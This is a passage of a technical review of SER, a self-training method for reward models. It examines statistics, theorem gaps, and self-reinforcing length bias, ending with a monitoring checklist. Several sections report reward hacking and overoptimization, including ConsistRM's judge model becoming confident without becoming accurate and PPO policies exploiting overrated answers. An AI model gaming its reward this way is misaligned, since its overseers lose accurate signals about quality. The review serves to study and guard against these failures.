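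On HH-RLHF, Llama 3 8B's SER policy won 28% of comparisons with the SFT model and lost 17%, and Mistral's won 18% and lost 11%. Against the full-data policy, Llama 3 8B's SER policy won 22% and lost 24%, while Mistral's won 19% and lost 16%.

On StackOverflow, Huang and colleagues compared SER only with the full-data baseline, but they added a fourth model, Llama 3 70B. SER's policies won slightly more often than they lost for all four models, by margins of 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points. The percentages are consistent with a test of 200 questions, in which case the largest margin would be 58 wins to 49 losses, a difference that could easily be luck.

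The HH-RLHF policies also have full counts from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, two sets of test questions for chat models. The last column below uses a sign test, which ignores ties, to give the probability of a split at least this uneven if each policy were equally likely to win.

| Test | Model | SER against | Wins | Ties | Losses | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Llama 3 8B | SFT model | 116 | 112 | 92 | 0.11 |
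| | Llama 3 8B | Full data | 96 | 110 | 114 | 0.24 |
| | Mistral 7B | SFT model | 73 | 199 | 48 | 0.03 |
| | Mistral 7B | Full data | 61 | 214 | 45 | 0.15 |
| Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B | SFT model | 70 | 379 | 51 | 0.10 |
| | Llama 3 8B | Full data | 62 | 363 | 75 | 0.31 |
| | Mistral 7B | SFT model | 41 | 435 | 24 | 0.05 |
| | Mistral 7B | Full data | 34 | 442 | 24 | 0.24 |

Only Mistral's two results against its SFT model are significant at the usual 5% level, and the Arena-Hard result only barely is. The MT-Bench p-values are probably too low, because verdicts on the same question aren't independent. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, so the 320 verdicts presumably include four per question.

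SER's policies beat the SFT models in all six comparisons across HH-RLHF, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, so the improvement is probably real but modest. The comparisons with full data show no clear difference, but they are too small to rule out a moderate one.

Even if the final policy clearly beat the SFT model, that wouldn't show that self-labelling helped, because the SFT model had no reinforcement learning. PPO against the seed reward model might have produced the same improvement. Huang and colleagues didn't train a policy that way, and that comparison is probably the most important experiment missing from the paper. SER is meant to produce better policies, but the results only show that the extra loops produce more accurate reward models.

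Huang and colleagues argue that more accurate reward models led to better policies. The HH-RLHF results fit this. Llama 3 8B's SER reward model was less accurate than the full-data one, and its policy lost slightly more often than it won. Mistral's SER reward model was more accurate than the full-data one, and its policy won more often than it lost. But Mistral's lead in accuracy was only 0.13 points, too small to explain much. On StackOverflow, Mistral's SER reward model was 0.3 points less accurate than the full-data one, yet its policy came out 4 points ahead.

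No people judged the policies' answers, and GPT-4o's preferences may differ from users' in ways that matter here. For example, it was instructed to award a point for answers clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, which many users presumably don't care about.

### Repeat runs, rival methods and follow-up

The accuracy figures appear to come from single runs, and a reward model's accuracy can vary a lot between runs. When Xu and colleagues repeated each of their main experiments with five random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training), the accuracy of an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model had a standard deviation of 2.0 to 4.8 points, depending on the dataset. SER's accuracy probably varies less, because Huang and colleagues trained on far more labels than Xu and colleagues did.

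Suppose SER's results have a standard deviation of 1 point across runs. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so Mistral's lead of 0.13 on HH-RLHF and Llama 3 8B's lead of 0.54 on UltraFeedback would be too small to distinguish from chance. The averages are more reliable because they cover 12 combinations of model and dataset. The average shortfall of 0.3 points would have a standard error of about 0.4, so SER could be equal to full data or about a point worse. The average gain of 7.88 points over the seed models would be far too large to be due to chance.

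Huang et al. also didn't compare SER with any other self-training method. The method from He et al. was the natural candidate, since it was already published and uses the same kind of data. Without that comparison, a user has no evidence that SER's two statuses work better than the single confidence threshold used by He et al.

Later work hasn't filled these gaps. SER appears to have no published replication, and no later paper seems to use it as a baseline. *Self-Improving Model Steering* (2025) lists SER in its references. The reviews of related methods by Lee and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues discuss He and colleagues' method but don't mention SER.

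## How errors reinforce themselves, and how to catch them

SER's reward model learns from its own labels, so a mistake in one loop can become training data for the next. Huang and colleagues offer two theorems to argue that this does little harm, but both have gaps that help show what can go wrong.

### What the theorems leave out

According to Theorem 1, accuracy never falls between loops, but it fell in Llama 2 13B's second loop. The theorem assumes that the seed model beats chance and that more than half of the labels that pass the filter are correct. Huang and colleagues argue that training on such labels reinforces correct predictions. But it also reinforces incorrect ones, and these assumptions don't ensure that the first effect is larger.

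Suppose a model ranks 700 of 1,000 pairs correctly. It is confident about 400 of the pairs because one answer is much longer, and it gets 240 of those right (60%). On the other 600, it relies on other features and gets 460 right (77%). The model then trains on its 400 confident labels, all of which favour the longer answer. If it learns to always pick the longer answer, and longer answers are better in 60% of all pairs, its accuracy will fall from 70% to 60%. Both conditions hold before and after this training.

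A more useful condition is that the model's confident labels are clearly more accurate than its rankings overall. Meeting this condition wouldn't guarantee improvement, but this model would have failed it. Huang and colleagues call their analysis rigorous in the appendix, but acknowledge in their discussion that a rigorous analysis is still needed.

Theorem 2 covers PPO. It assumes that the reward model's score $r$ is within $\epsilon$ of the true reward $r^*$ for every possible answer, and concludes that PPO finds a nearly optimal policy:

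$$|r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)| \le \epsilon \;\text{ for all } x, y \quad\Longrightarrow\quad J^*(\pi^*) - J^*(\hat\pi) \le K\epsilon$$

Here $J^*$ is a policy's average true reward, $\pi^*$ is the best policy, $\hat\pi$ is the one PPO finds, and $K$ is a constant. The proof has a gap because the results it cites show only that training reaches a point where small changes no longer help, which may be far from the best policy.

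The bigger practical problem is that $\epsilon$ must bound the reward model's error on every answer. Suppose the model is off by at most 0.05 on 9,999 answers out of 10,000 and overrates the last one by 0.8. Its accuracy on test pairs would barely change, but $\epsilon$ would be 0.8, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless on a scale from 0 to 1. PPO searches for high-scoring answers, so it may well find the overrated one. Huang and colleagues link the two theorems by saying that better accuracy shrinks $\epsilon$, but accuracy measures how often the model ranks ordinary answers correctly, while $\epsilon$ is its largest error on any answer.

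### How a bias feeds itself

Random labelling errors partly cancel out, but errors caused by a bias all train the model towards the same rule. For example, a reward model might add 0.3 points to an answer's raw score for being correct and 0.3 points for every 100 extra words. Suppose the unlabelled data include 100 pairs in which one answer is 300 words longer than the other. The longer answer is the correct one in 60 pairs and the wrong one in 40.

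The model labels the longer answer as better in all 100 pairs. The score gap is 1.2 points when the longer answer is correct and 0.6 when it is wrong, so a filter that requires a gap of 0.5 keeps all 100. The same filter discards pairs whose answers are equally long, because correctness alone creates a gap of only 0.3. The model always ranks those pairs correctly, and they are the ones that would train it to give more weight to correctness.

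During retraining, all 100 labels push the bonus for length up. For correctness, 60 labels push the bonus up and 40 push it down, which leaves a net push one-fifth as strong. If each loop adds 0.4 to the bonus for 300 extra words, it adds only 0.08 to the bonus for correctness:

| | Seed model | After loop 1 | After loop 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for a correct answer | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Bonus for 300 extra words | 0.90 | 1.30 | 1.70 |
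| Extra words needed to cancel out correctness | 100 | 88 | 81 |
| Confidence in each of the 40 wrong labels | 65% | 72% | 78% |

The seed model scores the right answer above a wrong answer that is 90 words longer, but after one loop the model scores the wrong answer higher. The model also becomes more confident in its 40 wrong labels, so a stricter filter in a later loop would be less likely to remove them.

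The run would look like a success if judged only by the model's own scores, because the gaps would be wider and the labels more confident. The effect would probably be weaker in real reward models than in this example, because they learn many features at once and the human labels in the training set counteract the bias. How much weaker depends on the ratio of self-labels to human labels.

### Evidence from a similar method

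The self-training method of He and colleagues gives some evidence on how often this happens. These are its RewardBench scores, where "self-trained" means after three rounds:

| Model | Stage | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1/16 of labels | 96.09 | 40.79 | 62.37 | 76.11 | 68.83 |
| | Self-trained | 98.32 | 59.21 | 85.68 | 93.57 | 84.19 |
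| | All labels | 98.60 | 65.35 | 88.81 | 92.07 | 86.21 |
| Gemma 2B | 1/4 of labels | 90.78 | 35.96 | 31.38 | 51.61 | 52.44 |
| | Self-trained | 94.41 | 35.65 | 53.79 | 66.33 | 62.54 |
| | All labels | 94.97 | 37.50 | 61.76 | 68.81 | 65.76 |
| PairRM | No new labels | 90.22 | 53.29 | 39.80 | 48.80 | 58.03 |
| | Self-trained | 91.51 | 42.98 | 88.91 | 57.09 | 70.12 |

Llama 3 8B is the encouraging case, where self-training closed 88% of the gap to the model trained on all the labels. It also raised accuracy on Chat Hard from well below chance to 59%, so training on its own labels can sometimes correct a model's systematic errors, presumably because what it learns from other pairs carries over. But Chat Hard accuracy had reached 64.04% in the second round before falling almost five points in the third, while the average kept rising.

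The results for PairRM, a small reward model with 0.4 billion parameters, show how a rising average can hide a decline in one category. PairRM had already been trained to judge preferences, so He and colleagues gave it no further human labels. Its average score rose by 12 points, almost entirely because of Safety, while its Chat Hard score fell by 10 points to below chance.

Gemma 2B shows a similar drop in Chat Hard, from 50.00 to 35.96, which He and colleagues attribute to length. The Chat section tends to favour longer answers and Chat Hard favours shorter ones, and they say a small model has trouble scoring well on both. The drop came when Gemma trained on the human labels, and self-training then left the score where it was. The loop preserved a bias that the human labels had introduced, which is a milder failure than creating one. Length might also explain PairRM's drop, but that drop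 came during self-training.

Gemma's confidence didn't outgrow its accuracy overall. Its predicted probabilities were often too low before self-training and matched its accuracy more closely afterwards, which is evidence against the worst version of the worry. But a model can be well calibrated on average and still be wrong most of the time in one category, as Gemma was on Chat Hard, where its accuracy was 36%.

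He and colleagues also ran a version of the comparison most needed to evaluate SER. They had Gemma label the same answers before and after self-training, then trained a policy on each set of labels with Direct Preference Optimization. On MT-Bench, the policy scored 1.76 out of 10 with the labels from before self-training and 2.29 with those from after, compared with 1.41 for the untrained model. All three scores are very low, but they suggest that self-training the model that labels the data can improve the policy trained on its labels.

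### When the policy finds the errors

Errors can also grow through the policy. If a reward model overrates length, PPO will train the policy to write longer answers. If the reward model then labels those answers for its next round of training, its bias has already shaped the data. The SER experiments included only the first half of this loop, because Huang and colleagues never retrained the reward model on the policy's new answers.

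"Self-Evolved Reward Learning" didn't properly test for overoptimization. Its learning curve for PPO plots the reward model's own score, which would rise whether or not the answers were improving. GPT-4o did judge the finished policies, and their modest wins over the SFT models suggest that overoptimization didn't wipe out the gains. But the published results would look the same if a policy had peaked at 600 steps and got worse until 1,200.

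*GRAM-R²* (2025) ran a better test. It trained policies with PPO against several reward models and used a separate reward model, called an oracle, to score the answers throughout training. With the ordinary reward models, the oracle's scores began to fall early in training while the reward models' own scores kept rising. This happened even though those reward models had learned from about a million labelled pairs and had decent accuracy, scoring 76% and 79% on the RM-Bench benchmark.

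With GRAM-R² as the reward model, the oracle's score kept improving. GRAM-R² is self-trained, so self-training doesn't necessarily make overoptimization worse. The researchers credit both the self-training and the reasoning the model writes before each verdict, but their PPO results don't separate the effects of the two. The oracle is also just another reward model, so it is a weaker judge than people would be.

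Overoptimization can also happen without reinforcement learning. In the same work, when an open reward model called Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B picked from several answers to coding problems, its choices got significantly worse as the number of answers grew, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer that the model overrates.

Models that reward themselves directly can fail in a similar way. In *ConsistRM* (2026), a Qwen3 4B model learned by reinforcement learning to write critiques of two answers and pick the better one. Part of its reward depended on its critiques agreeing with each other. When the researchers rewarded confident wording instead, accuracy on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons, fell from 56.1% to 50.3%, about where the model had started. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which the model becomes confident without becoming right. Its score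 on RewardBench hardly changed, so testing on that benchmark alone would have missed the failure. The model did not collapse completely, but it lost its gain because it was rewarded for confidence, which SER also selects for.

Letting the reward model label the policy's new answers might not help much. Xu and colleagues flipped 20% of the human labels and varied which language models had written the unlabelled answers. Self-training added 3.2 points when the unlabelled answers came from the same models as the labelled ones, but only 0.7 when they all came from different models. A policy's answers move away from the original data as it trains, so self-labels on them probably help less too.

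### What later methods do about it

The simplest safeguard is to run the model several times and take a majority vote, as GRAM-R² does. It also discards malformed reasoning and keeps the labels with the highest confidence. Keeping 500,000 of the 750,000 pairs in each round worked better than keeping 300,000 or 700,000. For SER, however, Huang and colleagues tried three values for each threshold, and the loosest worked best every time. How strict the filter should be probably depends on the seed model, and GRAM-R²'s was much stronger than SER's.

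The written reasoning seems to matter more than the filtering. GRAM-R² scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, while the version closest to SER, which trained on its own labels without any reasoning, scored 80.4%. No experiment isolates the effect of the votes or the format checks.

ConsistRM adds eight current votes to its average of past labels. Removing the past labels lowered the average score across five benchmarks by 3.2 points, and removing the current votes lowered it by 1.2. Label accuracy rose from 80% to 91.5% during training. The researchers describe the method as free of human labels, but they used the true labels beforehand to remove pairs that the model always got right.

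Votes and memory are good at removing random errors, but they can't remove a stable bias. The length-biased model above would prefer the longer answer in all eight votes and in every round, so its unanimous votes would look very reliable. Correcting such a bias requires information from outside the model.

After each pass through the training data, Xu and colleagues use human-labelled pairs to estimate how often a given score belongs to a preferred answer, and only then decide which self-labels to trust. This calibration wasn't enough by itself, even when the model was restarted each round. Without the penalty that keeps scores comparable between prompts, adding self-labelled data lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points for users whose preferences the model had trained on. With the penalty, self-labelled data raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points.

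This is the clearest evidence here that self-labels can damage a reward model even with a confidence filter. It is also directly relevant to SER's Status 1, which has no such penalty. Xu and colleagues reuse the training pairs for calibration, which probably makes the scores look more reliable than they are. Anyone copying this step should use labelled pairs that the model hasn't trained on.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) relied much more on people. They started with public preference data whose labels were of uncertain quality, had people verify a small part of it, and trained a "gold" reward model on only the verified pairs. One of their filters kept a pair only if its label agreed with the gold model and with either a group of language models or their best current reward model. About 5 million pairs passed.

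In their experiments, adding pairs that people had checked raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points over the starting model, while adding pairs that only language models had checked raised it by 0.1. In another test, adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought no improvement. The gain also depended on how carefully people judged the pairs. Quick judgments added 0.4 points, while judgments made with guidelines, search engines and other tools added 3.2.

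An SER user could use the seed model as a gold model with little extra work, since it too has learned only from human labels. Requiring later models to agree with it would catch biases that appear during the loops, but not those the seed model already had. A gold model built on a different base model, or trained on more careful labels, would catch more.

None of these filters covers the answers that a policy generates during PPO. The most direct remedy is to have people compare some of those answers and retrain the reward model on the results, as Bai and colleagues did. This gives up part of SER's saving on human labels, but a few hundred comparisons cost little compared with labelling a whole dataset.

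### A checklist for running the loop

1. Keep a human-labelled test set that plays no part in training, tuning or stopping, and use it to compare the final model with the seed model. If the score gaps have grown but accuracy hasn't, the loops have added only confidence.
2. Measure the accuracy of the kept labels in every loop. One way is to put about 1,000 human-labelled pairs into the unlabelled pool, hide their labels, and see how many of those that pass the filter are right. Delete these pairs before retraining. If the kept labels are no more accurate than the model's rankings overall, the filter is selecting for a bias.
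3. Break accuracy down by category, and by whether the better answer is the longer or the shorter one. A rising average with one falling category is the pattern that PairRM showed. A growing advantage on pairs where the longer answer is better points to length bias.
4. Check calibration on labelled pairs outside the training set. Of the labels with about 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. If that share falls from loop to loop, confidence is growing faster than accuracy.
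5. Have people label a sample of the pairs that the filter rejects. At Huang and colleagues' estimated price, 200 labels cost about $130. Low accuracy is normal here, but a type of pair that the filter almost always rejects, or on which the model does worse than chance, is a blind spot that more loops are unlikely to fix. Add these labels to the training set.
6. Stop when accuracy on a separate set of human labels no longer improves, even if plenty of confident pairs remain. Confident pairs without better accuracy are a symptom of self-reinforcement. During PPO, have people compare answers from successive checkpoints, and stop when they start to prefer the earlier ones. If the reward is still rising at that point, the policy is overoptimizing.
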